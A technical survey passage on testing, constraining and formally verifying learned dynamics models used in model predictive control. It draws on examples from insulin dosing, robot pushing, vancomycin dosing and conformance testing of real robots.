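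*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) formally defines a learned model as exploitable if it reverses the real system's ranking of some pair of control policies. The paper proves that this is essentially unavoidable on large sets of policies. The only exceptions are models that rank every policy as the real system does or rank them all equal. Because a reversal can be too small to matter, the paper also derives a safe horizon within which no reversal exceeds a chosen size.

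Exploitation of model errors isn't always severe. *Dream-MPC* (2026) reports small differences between predicted and actual returns on a simulated swinging robot, and suggests that the short horizon and constant replanning may explain this. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compares several planners and finds them all optimistic by similar amounts. It finds no evidence that the planner that used derivatives exploited the model more than sampling did. The comparison doesn't include recorded actions, so it can't show how much of the optimism came from planning. The size of the effect seems to depend on the model, the horizon and the length of the search, so engineers have to measure it for each controller.

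The measurements can also improve the model. In *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), the model sometimes predicted that a simulated robot arm moving a cube would attach the cube even when its grasp missed. The researchers ran the planner, collected its failures, retrained the model on them and then retrained the planner. On the harder tasks, the success rate rose from 83.4% to 88.6% with one type of model and from 66.6% to 84.8% with another.

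### Stronger tests

A multi-step test compares the whole predicted trajectory with what the plant does. *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models* (2022) runs the model on its own output and reports the error separately at each step ahead. For MPC, the test inputs should be the ones the controller plans, but MPC carries out only the first input of each plan, so normal operation doesn't reveal what the rest would have done. In a simulator, engineers can save the state, carry out the full plan and reset, as Liu and colleagues did. On a real plant, they can usually carry out the full plan only if it is safe to complete without feedback. The sign of the error also matters. In the temperature example, a prediction half a degree too high near the upper limit wastes energy, while one half a degree too low lets the temperature exceed the limit.

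Engineers should also report the error for each part of the operating range and treat parts with little data as untested. If the range of each state and input is divided into ten intervals, the temperature example, which has one state and one input, has 100 cells to fill with data. A plant with six states and inputs in total has a million. Full coverage soon becomes impossible as states and inputs are added, so the test has to concentrate on the cells that the controller will use.

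An optimiser can search the range for the input with the largest error, as an alternative to sampling. In the temperature example, the search would lead to the edge of the permitted range, where the model is worst. At inputs with no recorded data, the search needs another reference to compare the model with, such as a more detailed simulator or a physical law that the prediction must obey.

The last of these tests runs the controller and a simulated plant together. The simulator should not be the one that produced the training data, because the model will have learned that simulator's mistakes. For example, Halilovic and colleagues' tests of their laser controller couldn't have exposed an error in the physics solver, because the same solver supplied both the training data and the simulated plate.

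*Statistical Verification of Autonomous Systems using Surrogate Models and Conformal Inference* (Fan, Qin and colleagues, 2020) describes how to organise such trials. Engineers choose a probability distribution for whatever is uncertain, such as sensor errors, and simulate many runs with values drawn from it. They record the margin by which each run met or missed the requirement, then fit a simple model to these margins. The model is used to divide the range of uncertain values into safe, unsafe and undecided regions, and engineers can split the undecided ones and test them further. The method attaches a probability to its verdicts, which holds only for the distribution the engineers chose.

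Closed-loop trials can also show which component causes a failure. *Replanning in Planar Pushing with Learned Dynamics* (2026) tests an object-pushing controller under dynamics that differ from those it was trained on. Success fell as the difference grew. A rule that replanned whenever the object strayed from the prediction was triggered at 10% of eligible steps under the training dynamics and at 56% under the largest mild change, but replanning with the same wrong model did not recover the lost successes. Replacing the learned model with the simulator recovered most of the loss under mild changes, so the model's errors were the main cause. Under larger changes, exact predictions helped progressively less, so the planner's candidate plans and horizon would also have had to change.

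### More insulin must lower glucose

People with type 1 diabetes don't produce insulin, the hormone that lets cells take up glucose from the blood. An artificial pancreas measures their glucose, predicts future levels and sets the dose of an insulin pump. Current commercial devices can only lower glucose, so if they give too much insulin, the patient has to eat or drink sugar. Very low glucose can cause coma or death.

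A model used to control insulin delivery must predict lower glucose when the insulin dose increases and everything else stays the same. This is hard to learn from recorded data because patients take large doses just before meals, and the meals then raise their glucose. Meal records are often unreliable or missing, so a network trained only on doses and glucose can learn that insulin raises glucose.

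Kushner, Sankaranarayanan and Breton (2020) checked whether this happens in *Conformance Verification for Neural Network Models of Glucose-Insulin Dynamics*. They trained three small networks on sensor and pump records from a clinical trial. Each network uses the last 30 minutes of glucose readings and insulin doses to predict glucose 60 minutes ahead. One is an ordinary network, one processes glucose and insulin separately in its first layer, and one adds limits on the signs of its weights. The networks' typical errors were almost identical, at 46, 47 and 46 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), compared with 56 for predicting that glucose stays the same.

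To test the law that extra insulin must not raise glucose, the researchers gave two copies of a network the same inputs, except that one copy received up to 0.1 units more insulin at one moment. An optimisation solver then searched for the inputs that maximised the difference between that copy's predicted glucose and the other's. If the maximum is zero or negative, the network obeys the law everywhere in the tested range. Both networks without sign limits broke it, and in places an extra 0.1 units raised the predicted glucose by about 25 mg/dL.

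The solver's first counterexamples used glucose patterns that rarely occur in patients, so they might not have mattered in practice. The researchers therefore repeated the search on 10,800 glucose sequences from the trial, varying only the insulin. The violations were nearly as large. In one sequence, glucose had fallen from 81 to 43 mg/dL, which is dangerously low. Raising a dose given 15 minutes earlier from 0.21 to 0.31 units raised the model's predicted glucose from 181 to 208 mg/dL. A controller using this model could respond to low glucose with more insulin.

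Uneven data probably made the violations worse. About 98% of the recorded insulin values were below 0.1 units, and only 6% of the glucose readings were in the low range. The violations were smaller at high glucose than at normal or low glucose. Kushner and colleagues suggest this is because patients with high glucose often take a correcting dose without a meal, so those records show insulin's own effect.

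The third network satisfies the law by construction. Its weights from the insulin inputs can't be positive and the later weights on those paths can't be negative, so more insulin can't raise the prediction. This works only because the network's activation functions never decrease. *Deep Learning for Stable Monotone Dynamical Systems* (Wang, Gao and Pajic, 2020) uses non-negative weights in a similar way for biological systems in which a larger state now means a larger state later. But it softens the limits to make training easier, and its networks satisfied the property at most test points but not all.

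Predicting the right direction is only a minimum requirement. A network in which insulin has no effect would also pass Kushner and colleagues' test. Suppose one unit really lowers glucose by 50 mg/dL, but the model predicts 25. To bring a patient from 220 to 120, the controller would plan four units, enough to lower glucose by 200. Later readings would reveal the error, but the controller couldn't take the dose back, and insulin can take up to 90 minutes to start working and stays in the body for hours.

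Prendin, Pavan and colleagues (2023), in *The importance of interpreting machine learning models for blood glucose prediction*, trained two networks on one patient's records. One had a fixed layer that preprocessed the insulin doses and meals. The network without this layer had a slightly lower error at 30 minutes (21.4 against 21.7 mg/dL), but an analysis of how each input affected its predictions showed that insulin raised predicted glucose, when insulin actually lowers glucose. The researchers then put each network into a program that suggests corrective doses, and replayed five periods after meals in a separate simulator fitted to the patient. With the network that had insulin's effect reversed, the program never suggested a dose, and glucose was in the healthy range 60.9% of the time, compared with 80.7% with the other network.

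### Constraining the model instead of only testing it

A physical law can also limit what the model is able to predict. Sridhar, Dutta and colleagues (2022), in *Guaranteed Conformance of Neurosymbolic Models to Natural Constraints*, start from a reference model that obeys the law but may be less accurate than a network. They divide the input space into cells, sample the reference model in each one to estimate its lowest and highest outputs, and then compute the prediction as

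$$\text{Lo}(s)+\sigma(f(s))\,(\text{Up}(s)-\text{Lo}(s)),$$

where $s$ is the state and input, $f$ is the network, $\sigma$ squeezes its output to between 0 and 1, and $\text{Lo}$ and $\text{Up}$ are the limits for the cell that contains $s$. The network can adjust the prediction within those limits but can't leave them.

For glucose, the reference was a linear model whose insulin coefficients had to be negative, and the data came from a simulated patient. The researchers increased the insulin in each test sequence by a random amount and recorded how much the predicted glucose rose, although more insulin should have lowered it. The table shows the results without a unit because the paper gives none.

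| Model | Largest violation | Average violation |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 3.836 | 1.315 |
| Network with a penalty during training | 3.807 | 1.245 |
| Constrained, 1,000 cells | 0.916 | 0.0092 |
| Constrained, 1,500 cells | 0.205 | 0.0027 |
| Constrained, 2,000 cells | 0.178 | 0.0026 |

The penalty hardly helped, while the constrained networks reduced the average violation more than a hundredfold with similar prediction error. Some violations remained because the limits keep the network close to the reference model but don't force its prediction to fall as insulin rises. Within a cell, the prediction can still rise with insulin, though by less when the cell is smaller. The test used random increases in insulin, so a solver like the one Kushner and colleagues used might find larger violations. If the reference model is wrong about a patient, the limits also keep the network close to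 that error.

In a driving simulator, both the plain network and the one with the penalty wrongly predicted that a car at rest with no throttle would drift away. The constrained networks predicted little or no movement.

### Is the predicted motion physically possible?

Some checks need no law about cause and effect, such as whether a predicted motion exceeds a machine's known top speed. Engineers often know few such limits and have only recordings to compare with. Barak Or (2026), in *Can Predicted Dynamics Exist in the Physical World?*, compares several checks of this kind on recordings of a robot pusher. Each example contains 3.2 seconds of positions and commands. One check measures whether the positions change unusually abruptly. Another uses five small networks to predict each next position from the current position and command, and measures how much the predictions differ from the recorded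 position.

The test used 700 unaltered examples and 5,250 that a program had altered, for instance by delaying the positions or reversing part of the commands. Each check's score is the probability that it rates a random altered example as more suspicious than a random unaltered one, so 0.5 is chance. Checking only for abrupt changes scored 0.592, because motion can be smooth and still not follow from the commands. Checking for disagreement with the predicted positions scored 0.982. Taking the largest of several scaled checks scored lower, at 0.957, despite using more information.

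These figures overstate how well the second check works, because every alteration changed either the positions or the commands, but not both. That is the kind of mismatch the check detects. Nobody labelled the examples as physically possible or impossible, and the five networks are also learned models. The study therefore shows how to find predictions that disagree with recorded behaviour, but it does not answer the question in its title.

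### Rare modes and the limits of sampling

Many plants have distinct modes of behaviour, such as a valve that sticks or a robot arm that touches a wall. If a mode appears in a fraction $r$ of independent tests, the probability that $N$ tests all miss it is

$$(1-r)^N.$$

If a mode appears on average once in 1,000 tests, the probability that 1,000 tests all miss it is $0.999^{1000}\approx 0.37$. Reducing that probability to 5% takes about 3,000 tests. A building controller that acts every 15 minutes makes about 35,000 decisions a year, so it would encounter a mode this rare about 35 times. The formula assumes that the tests are independent. A thousand consecutive readings from one summer afternoon are so alike that they are equivalent to far fewer independent tests, and none of them will show a mode that occurs only in winter.

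*An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) studies what happens when a controller uses a model that a large language model has written as a program from sampled data. A program passes the test if it reproduces the samples. In one experiment, a simulated cart earns a small reward on the left and a large one on the right, but a wall blocks the way to the right. A model that omits the wall is exactly correct until the cart touches the wall. With the wall in one position, 1.1% of random runs reached it, so a test of 40 runs would miss it 63% of the time. Two independent sets of 40 runs would both miss it 40% of the time.

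MPC with the wall-free model drove the cart into the wall in all 20 episodes and kept it there. Its average return was 0.02, against 17.77 with the true dynamics. Replanning didn't help, because at every step the model again predicted that the cart would move through the wall. A stricter error tolerance wouldn't have revealed the problem, because the model has no error until the cart reaches the wall.

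Smooth models can't hide an error so well. Suppose the model and the plant each have a Lipschitz constant of at most $L$, and they differ by $\eta$ at some point. Their difference can shrink by at most $2L$ per unit of distance, so it stays above a tolerance $\varepsilon$ everywhere within a distance of

$$\frac{\eta-\varepsilon}{2L}.$$

If the prediction error has a finite Lipschitz constant $L$, a large error must occupy a region that random tests have some chance of hitting. When a cart hits a wall, it stops abruptly, so no finite $L$ applies and the region can be arbitrarily small.

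Aguilar Martín used this argument to work out what the cart's test certifies. At a chosen confidence level, it rules out any model with $L$ up to 5.77 that has an error as large as the one at the wall. But random runs seldom reach the states and inputs that an optimiser evaluates, and the region this result covers contained only 1.9% of those the planner evaluated while it was driving the cart into the wall.

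Even when the data include the mode, the learned model may miss it. In this cart experiment and a similar one with a pendulum, every set of samples without a contact led to an accepted model that lacked the mode. When the samples included contacts, OpenAI's GPT-5.x models wrote the exact rule in 105 of 111 attempts. But when the obstacle was a region in a plane, such as a disc, none of 156 attempts recovered it.

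When engineers can provoke a mode on purpose, by closing a valve or bringing the arm up to the wall, they can therefore find it more efficiently that way than by running more random tests. They can also take test inputs from the plans that the optimiser evaluates, which would have led straight to the wall in the cart experiment. However, engineers can provoke only the modes they have thought of, and testing the optimiser's plans requires a simulator that contains the mode.

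## Proving bounds on what a learned model can predict

Tests only sample a model's predictions, so they can miss an important one, as random runs missed the cart's wall. Neural network verification can cover every input in a region, with proofs of the form "for every input in this set, the output lies in that set". Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, note that deciding such statements exactly is NP-complete for the most popular kinds of network, so no known method is fast in every case. Many tools therefore compute an over-approximation, a set that is guaranteed to contain every possible output but may be larger than necessary. If this set meets the requirement, so does every output. If it doesn't, the check is inconclusive.

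### Bounding a two-neuron network by hand

Suppose engineers use a small network as the learned part of the temperature example, and their data stop at a deviation of 6 degrees. The true self-heating is $0.1x$. The network computes

$$N(x)=0.1\,h_1-0.1\,h_2,\qquad h_1=\max(0,x),\qquad h_2=\max(0,x-6).$$

The function $\max(0,\cdot)$, called a ReLU, is a common activation function. From 0 to 6 degrees the second neuron is off and the network is exactly right. Above 6 degrees the second neuron cancels any further rise, so the output stays at 0.6. For deviations between 4 and 10 degrees, the output therefore ranges from 0.4 to 0.6. Nobody can work out the range of a network with thousands of neurons by hand like this, so a tool needs a procedure for computing it.

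Interval propagation passes the lowest and highest possible values through the network, layer by layer. With $x$ between 4 and 10:

- $h_1$ lies between 4 and 10.
- The input to the second neuron lies between −2 and 4, so $h_2$ lies between 0 and 4.
- The highest output combines the highest $h_1$ with the lowest $h_2$, which gives $0.1\times10-0.1\times0=1.0$. The lowest is $0.1\times4-0.1\times4=0$.

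The result, 0 to 1.0, is correct but five times as wide as the true range. Its upper end requires $h_1=10$, which happens only at $x=10$, and $h_2=0$, which happens only when $x \le 6$. Interval propagation ignores that both neurons depend on the same $x$.

CROWN, a widely used family of methods, keeps this dependence by bounding each neuron with straight lines instead of fixed numbers. The first neuron needs no approximation, because $h_1=x$ throughout the region. The second one bends at 6 and lies between two lines:

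$$x-6\;\le\;h_2\;\le\;\tfrac23(x-4).$$

The upper line joins the neuron's values at the two ends of the region. Since $h_2$ enters the output with a negative weight, the output's upper bound uses the lower line and its lower bound uses the upper line:

$$N\le 0.1x-0.1(x-6)=0.6,\qquad N\ge 0.1x-\tfrac{0.2}{3}(x-4)\approx0.033x+0.267\ge0.4.$$

This is exactly the true range, because $x$ cancels in the upper bound. In a deeper network, CROWN starts at the output and substitutes lines layer by layer back to the input, so the sign of each neuron's effect on the output is already fixed when CROWN picks a line for it. Methods that work forwards pick lines without regard to later layers, and the looseness accumulates across layers.

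### Splitting the input region

CROWN is not always exact. Both neurons bend between −2 and 10, where the true range is 0 to 0.6. The usual choice of lines gives −0.2 to 1.0, and interval propagation gives −0.4 to 1.0. Changing the slopes of the lower lines can tighten CROWN's bounds, because a line through a ReLU's bend with a slope between 0 and 1 never rises above the ReLU. A lower line of slope 5/6 for the second neuron reduces the upper bound to 0.67, and one of slope 1/3 for the first neuron raises the lower bound to −0.07. Tools find such slopes by optimisation.

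Cutting the region at 4 and bounding each piece separately also improves the bounds. In the upper piece the bounds are exact, as above. In the lower piece the second neuron is always off, and the remaining neuron gives an output between 0 and 0.4. Together the pieces give exact bounds of 0 and 0.6.

The drawback of splitting is the number of pieces it creates. Halving every input range of a model with six states and inputs in total creates 64 pieces, and halving them again creates 4,096. The most effective verifiers, according to Manino and colleagues, therefore combine adjustable lines with a search that splits step by step. They can handle networks of more than a million neurons for some properties, such as whether small changes to a given input can alter a classifier's answer.

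### From one step to the whole horizon

MPC needs the reachable set at every step of the horizon, not just a bound on one prediction. The simplest method draws a box around the measured state, wide enough to cover the sensor error, and bounds the model's output over that box for the first planned input. The resulting output box becomes the starting box for the second step, and so on. Each box contains everything the model could predict from the one before it, so together the boxes bound the model's predictions over the whole horizon.

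These boxes usually grow with each step, and part of the growth is real. The model $x'=1.05x+u$, for example, widens any range of deviations by 5% a step. The linear bounds on the network add some looseness at every step, and the box shape adds more. Suppose a model with two states rotates the state by 45 degrees at each step, as an undamped oscillation would. A square of possible states keeps its size as it rotates. But the smallest upright box around a square turned by 45 degrees has sides $\sqrt2$ times as long, and the next step rotates that larger box. After eight steps the true set is the original square again, but the computed box is 16 times as wide.

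Several steps can be treated as a single large function and bounded together. Nath, Yin and Chou (2025), in *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners*, explain that this gives tighter sets than one-step boxes but takes more computation. They put the practical limit for verifying a controller and a plant in a loop at a few hundred neurons, because the sets become very loose for larger networks. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) describes early methods that bounded the network and then passed the bounds to a separate tool for the plant's equations, often with large over-approximation errors.

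### DiffReach

Shen and Chou (2026), in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics and Controllers*, present DiffReach, a tool that computes reachable sets fast enough to use while a robot is moving. It represents each set as a Taylor model, which is a polynomial plus an interval that bounds the polynomial's error. In the simplest version the polynomial is linear:

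$$x_k = c + A z + r,\qquad r\in I,$$

where $z$ stands for the uncertain starting state, $c$ and $A$ are a vector and a matrix, and $I$ is the error interval. In the rotation example, each step would multiply $A$ by a rotation matrix. After eight steps $A$ would be back where it started and the set would have its original size.

To pass such a set through a neural network, DiffReach uses CROWN with one change: the upper and lower lines must have the same slope. The output then has the form of a linear Taylor model again. In the two-neuron example with $x$ between 4 and 10, this gives

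$$N(x)=0.033x+r,\qquad 0.267\le r\le0.4.$$

The range, 0.4 to 0.73, is a little looser than before, but the next step starts with a formula in $x$ instead of just an interval. Earlier tools that combined the two techniques typically converted the set to a box when passing it from one to the other, which lost the dependence on $x$.

When the plant is described by a known differential equation, DiffReach approximates the solution over a short time interval by a polynomial and guesses an interval that bounds the error. It substitutes both into the equation and recomputes the error interval. If the new interval lies inside the guess, the polynomial and error interval together provably contain the exact solution. Otherwise, DiffReach enlarges the guess and tries again.

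Shen and Chou compared the tool with others on 128 random starting sets over ten steps. On a network with three layers of 96 neurons, the tool was about 100 times as fast as a CROWN computation that bounded all the steps jointly, and its sets were only slightly larger. On the known equations of a quadrotor, immrax, which propagates intervals, was slightly faster than the tool, but up to 95% of immrax's sets grew without limit.

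Splitting the starting set takes little computing time on a graphics processor because the pieces run in parallel. Using eight pieces reduced the reachable volume from 91.9 to 27.6 and raised the computing time from 2.1 to 4.8 milliseconds. Twenty steps of gradient-based refinement reduced the volume to 18.2 but took 108 milliseconds.

The largest test was a simulated swarm of six quadrotors with spring-like forces between them, which has 72 state variables. Over 100 steps of 0.02 seconds, the computed ranges of the positions were on average 1.37 times as wide as those from 100,000 random simulations. Random simulations miss some reachable states, so the true ratio is at most 1.37. The computation took 0.20 seconds, compared with 0.14 for a single quadrotor. On a simulated arm with ten joints, the computed range of the hand's position was 1.75 times as wide as the sampled one in one direction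 and 1.96 times in the other. With 512 pieces, these ratios fell to 1.53 and 1.44.

Longer horizons were harder to bound. The table gives the median ratio of computed to sampled volume for a quadrotor as the horizon grows to five times its original length.

| Horizon | 1× | 2× | 3× | 4× | 5× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned step-by-step model | 1.32 | 1.32 | 1.88 | 1.89 | 1.89 |
| Continuous equations with a neural controller | 1.86 | 2.16 | 3.83 | 3.87 | 18.62 |
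| The same, with eight pieces | 1.92 | 2.98 | 3.83 | 3.04 | 6.24 |

The figures exclude every run whose set became infinite, so they overstate the method's performance. The set became infinite in 42% of runs with the continuous equations, and splitting reduced this to 24%. The learned model that performed well in the first row was also small, with two layers of 64 neurons, and it predicted only the drone's three position coordinates.

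### Training a model to have small reachable sets

DiffReach can also compute how the size of a reachable set changes with the network's weights, so engineers can include that size in training. Shen and Chou minimise

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{pred}}+\lambda\,\mathcal L_{\text{reach}},$$

where $\mathcal L_{\text{pred}}$ is the usual multi-step prediction error, $\lambda$ is a weight, and $\mathcal L_{\text{reach}}$ averages $\log(1+V)$ over the training sequences, with $V$ the sum of the set's widths over all states and steps. Very large sets early in training would make this unstable, so they start with one-step predictions and lengthen the horizon gradually. On a quadrotor and on a task in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block, the resulting models had much smaller reachable sets and only slightly worse predictions. *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification*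 (2025) uses a similar penalty to train controllers for simulated vehicles.

A model with a small reachable set can still be inaccurate. In the temperature example, the faulty model with a factor of 1.05 widens a range of deviations by 28% in five steps, while the correct model with a factor of 1.1 widens it by 61%. A penalty on the size of the reachable set therefore favours the faulty model. Training on prediction error counteracts this bias only in states with data, so the model may understate how fast errors grow elsewhere.

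### Planning with reachable sets

The MPC in the DiffReach study is a sampling planner. For each candidate sequence of inputs it predicts the states, computes their reachable sets $\mathcal R_t$ and scores the plan by

$$\sum_t c(\hat x_t,u_t)+C\max\bigl(0,-G(\mathcal R_t)\bigr).$$

Here $c$ is the task cost and $G$ is negative when a set violates a requirement, for example by touching an obstacle. The weight $C$ sets the size of the penalty. The penalty is a soft constraint, as defined in the first section, so the planner can still choose a plan whose set touches the obstacle if every alternative scores worse. The planner then uses gradients to refine the best candidate and shrink its set further.

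Shen and Chou tested their planner in simulation with random disturbances to both the planned motion and the low-level control. With small disturbances or none, it succeeded about as often as ordinary MPC. With larger ones, the combination of reachable sets and specially trained models had the highest success rate, and ordinary MPC with ordinary models did much worse, especially on the quadrotor. In one failure, the ordinary planner placed the pusher so close to the block that it accidentally moved the block, and the planner could not recover.

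They also ran the planner on a real Kuka robot arm pushing a T-shaped block. It replanned about ten times a second, or five with gradient refinement. They call this evaluation "qualitative" and give no success rate, but it shows that the computation is fast enough for a real arm.

### When the proof fails

A proof can fail because the system is unsafe or because the over-approximation is too loose. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) met this problem with a simulated car in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*. Their controller caused no violations in 1,000 random runs, but reachability analysis found a possible violation after three steps. The runs may have missed a rare event, or the computed reachable set may have been too large.

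Retraining to remove a violation changes the controller everywhere and may create new failures. Kresse and colleagues used a controller that assigns one action to each cell of a grid, so they could change the action in individual cells. Their program worked backwards from the violation to find an earlier step where a different action would avoid it. For the car, it changed 39 cells in 42 seconds, and the repaired controller passed. The random runs had almost never visited some of those cells.

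In another test, on a car following a slower one, they obtained a guarantee for unlimited time. If the set of possible states after the next step lies inside the set already computed, later steps can't leave it either. All five of their repaired controllers met this condition within 200 steps. This system has only two state variables, the distance and the relative speed. In most systems, accumulating errors make the sets grow instead.

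### Vancomycert

*Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) avoids the growing sets by using a network verifier to prove one simple property and a proof assistant to prove the rest. The proof assistant, Rocq, is a program that checks each step of a mathematical proof written by people. The example is a neural network that doses vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys when its concentration is too high. Every 12 hours the network receives the drug concentration, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight, and sets the next dose. The concentration must never exceed a limit $C_{\text{safe}}$.

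The verifier alone could not prove this, because it handles only linear conditions on a single pass through the network. The concentration follows exponential curves, the treatment has no fixed number of doses, and the curves differ between patients. Sirman and colleagues therefore looked for a linear condition that would be enough. In their model of the body, the rise from a single dose climbs to a peak and then falls, and the height of the peak is proportional to the dose. If $p$ is the peak for one unit, the condition is

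$$c+p\,f(c)\le C_{\text{safe}}\quad\text{for every concentration }c\text{ from }0\text{ to }C_{\text{safe}},$$

where $f(c)$ is the network's dose. With a limit of 20 and a current concentration of 14, for example, the dose may add at most 6 at its peak. The verifier, called Marabou, can check this for all the permitted values of the five inputs.

A proof in Rocq then shows, by induction over the doses, that the concentration stays below the limit. Suppose it is below the limit when a dose is due. The time between doses is at least as long as a dose takes to peak, so the contribution of all earlier doses is already falling. The new dose adds at most the difference between the current concentration and the limit, so the concentration stays below the limit until the next dose. The proof treats the patient's constants as unknowns, so it holds for every patient whose constants the verifier has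 checked the network against.

Vancomycert demonstrates a method and is far from a usable treatment. The Rocq proof takes Marabou's result as an axiom, so a bug in Marabou would invalidate the theorem. The body model treats the patient as a single compartment, although more accurate models exist. The formal total counts only the doses that the network gives, so it omits any drug already in the blood at the start, even though that drug affects the first dose. The training data came from 50 simulated patients, and nobody evaluated how well the network treats an infection. The theorem would also hold for a network that gave almost no drug.

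### The network and the plant

A proof about a learned model covers the function, not the plant. In the two-neuron example, CROWN proves that the predicted self-heating never exceeds 0.6 degrees for deviations between 4 and 10, so a cooling input of 0.6 keeps every state predicted from that range at or below 10. But the plant heats itself by 1 degree at a deviation of 10, so with that cooling it would rise to 10.4.

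Shen and Chou acknowledge that "Guarantees are with respect to the learned dynamics". Their planning sets start from a box around the measured state, which has to account for sensing errors, model errors and disturbances together. The calculation leaves out any error that the plant adds at a later step. They suggest adding bounds on the model's error, which engineers would have to estimate from measurements of the plant.

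### Retraining, compression and numerical precision

A proof about a network uses its exact weights, so retraining, including online adaptation to a changing plant, voids the proof. So does compression, which engineers often use to fit networks on small computers, either by pruning, which removes weights or neurons, or by quantisation, which stores numbers with fewer digits. Sundaram, Ulmen and Görges, in *Model compression for neural network controllers*, tested such methods on a learned MPC agent and found that further training, which changes the weights again, is crucial for recovering performance after compression.

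Engineers can sometimes transfer a proof from the original network to its compressed version instead of verifying the compressed one from scratch. If the two networks' outputs differ by at most $\tau$ everywhere in a region, any bound on the original's output there holds for the compressed network after widening by $\tau$. Over a horizon, the differences compound like model errors, so with $\tau=0.01$ and a growth factor of 1.05, the bound after five steps has to widen by about 0.055. *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) uses the idea in reverse for classifiers. It verifies the smaller pruned network and transfers the result to the original if the winning margin exceeds $2\tau$. The factor is two because the scores of both competing classes can shift.

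Proving that $\tau$ is small is difficult. If we bound the two networks separately and find that each output lies between 0.4 and 0.6, we can conclude only that the outputs differ by at most 0.2. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) improves a method that bounds the difference directly by tracking it through both networks. *MUC-G4* (2025) reuses parts of the original proof. Much of that proof still held after quantisation, but less of it was useful after pruning, so verifying the pruned network took more computation. In practice, according to *SimCert* (2026), engineers mostly check pruned networks by testing, without a formal guarantee.

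A proof about a network can fail when the unchanged network runs on a real processor, because most verifiers assume exact arithmetic, while computers round results. Manino and colleagues give an example with SoftSign, an activation function that never decreases in exact arithmetic. In 32-bit arithmetic, raising its input from 15 to about 15.000003 lowers its output from 0.9375 to about 0.93749994. The glucose network in the previous section relied on activation functions that never decrease. A drop this small would hardly matter to a patient, but the guarantee no longer holds exactly. Manino and colleagues also tested eight tools that verify program code, including its rounding, on 912 pieces of neural network code. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict on 11% of them and a wrong one on 3%.

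Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, measured how much rounding affects robustness certificates for image classifiers, which state that no change to an image up to a given size can alter the classifier's answer. On three normally trained networks in 32-bit arithmetic, a search found no false certificate for test images at the standard sizes. Counterexamples existed only for specially constructed images and changes of around a millionth or less. With 16-bit numbers, which some accelerators use for speed, the corresponding changes were thousands of times larger.

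Murray then altered one network by adding a million to every neuron in its last hidden layer and subtracting the effect in the next. In exact arithmetic the two steps almost cancel, and the accuracy stayed at 98.3%. In 32-bit arithmetic, the large numbers caused rounding errors, and at least 24 of the 9,549 certified images had false certificates. A proof in exact arithmetic can't distinguish the altered network from the normal one. Murray therefore bounds the rounding error separately over the whole region and adds that bound to the margin that the verifier requires, much like $\tau$ above. Rocq has checked the theory, but the program that applies it is a separate Python implementation without a proof of its own.

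## Measuring the gap between the model and the real system

A proof about a learned model applies to the real system only if engineers can bound the model's error. They have to derive that bound from measurements, which cover only some of the states and inputs the controller may use, so every method also assumes something about the unmeasured cases.

### Conformance testing

Engineers can add an unknown disturbance to the model and make it just large enough to explain every measurement. In the temperature example, the faulty model becomes

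$$x' = 1.05x + u + w,\qquad |w|\le W,$$

and it now predicts a set of possible deviations instead of one. If measured behaviour always lies inside the predicted set, the model is conformant. Liu, Schürmann and Althoff (2021), in *Reachability-based Identification, Analysis, and Control Synthesis of Robot Systems*, describe the test for a physical system. Engineers apply known inputs from known starting states, compute the model's reachable set for each test, and check that the measured output lies inside it at every moment. They then choose the smallest uncertainty that passes.

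Suppose a test starts at 8 degrees with no heating or cooling, and the plant goes to 8.8 and then 9.68. With $W=0.42$, the predicted sets reach up to 8.82 and 9.68, so they just contain both measurements. But no single run of the model passes through both, because from 8.8 the model can reach at most $9.24+0.42=9.66$. The model needs $W=0.44$ to reproduce the run. MPC calls for this stricter requirement because the controller starts a new plan from each measured state.

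*Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff, 2026) gives one method for both requirements. It keeps the existing model, treats the starting state, inputs, disturbances and sensor noise as uncertain, and uses a linear program to find the smallest uncertainty widths that cover every measured run. For nonlinear models, it adds enough uncertainty to cover the linearisation error. On a simulated pendulum and a simulated drone, the models that met only the weaker requirement reproduced none of the unseen runs. The strictest version, which must also reproduce every measured change of state, made the drone's sets about 1.7 times as wide.

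How far a test generalises depends on the form of the uncertainty. A disturbance $w$ that covers the error at 10 degrees must have $W=0.5$, so the controller has to allow for half a degree of error even at the target, where the model is exact. If the engineers put the uncertainty in the coefficient instead, as $x'=(1.05+\delta)x+u$, a single noise-free test at 1 degree gives $\delta=0.05$, which is right for the whole range because the plant's error is proportional to the deviation. If the chosen form can't explain a measurement however wide its bounds are, the linear program has no solution, and the engineers know that the model lacks something.

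Conformance must hold for every run, so a single run outside the set refutes it, however many earlier runs stayed inside. Suppose engineers had tested only within a degree of the target and chosen $W=0.05$. A run that starts at 8 degrees would have an error of 0.4 at its first step, eight times the bound. Any proof that relied on the set would no longer apply to the plant. The engineers would have to enlarge $W$, recompute the reachable sets, and find out whether the cause was a faulty sensor, a changed plant or an untested region.

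A statistical claim allows some misses. If the linear program chooses $m$ widths from $n$ independent runs, Lützow and colleagues prove that the model covers a new run from the same distribution with an average probability of at least

$$1-\frac{m}{n+1}.$$

There is also a version with a stated confidence. For a pendulum model with five widths and 500 runs, the coverage is at least 95% with more than 99.9999% confidence. Raising the coverage to 98% at the same confidence takes about 1,160 runs.

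Lützow and colleagues tested the method on recordings of a real KUKA industrial robot. With seven widths and 200 half-second windows of motion, the guaranteed average coverage was about 97%, and the models covered about 98% of unseen windows. All the windows came from the same 34 recorded trajectories, so the result is weak evidence about other movements. The test also did not involve controlling the robot. They note that the guarantee does not hold when operating conditions change.

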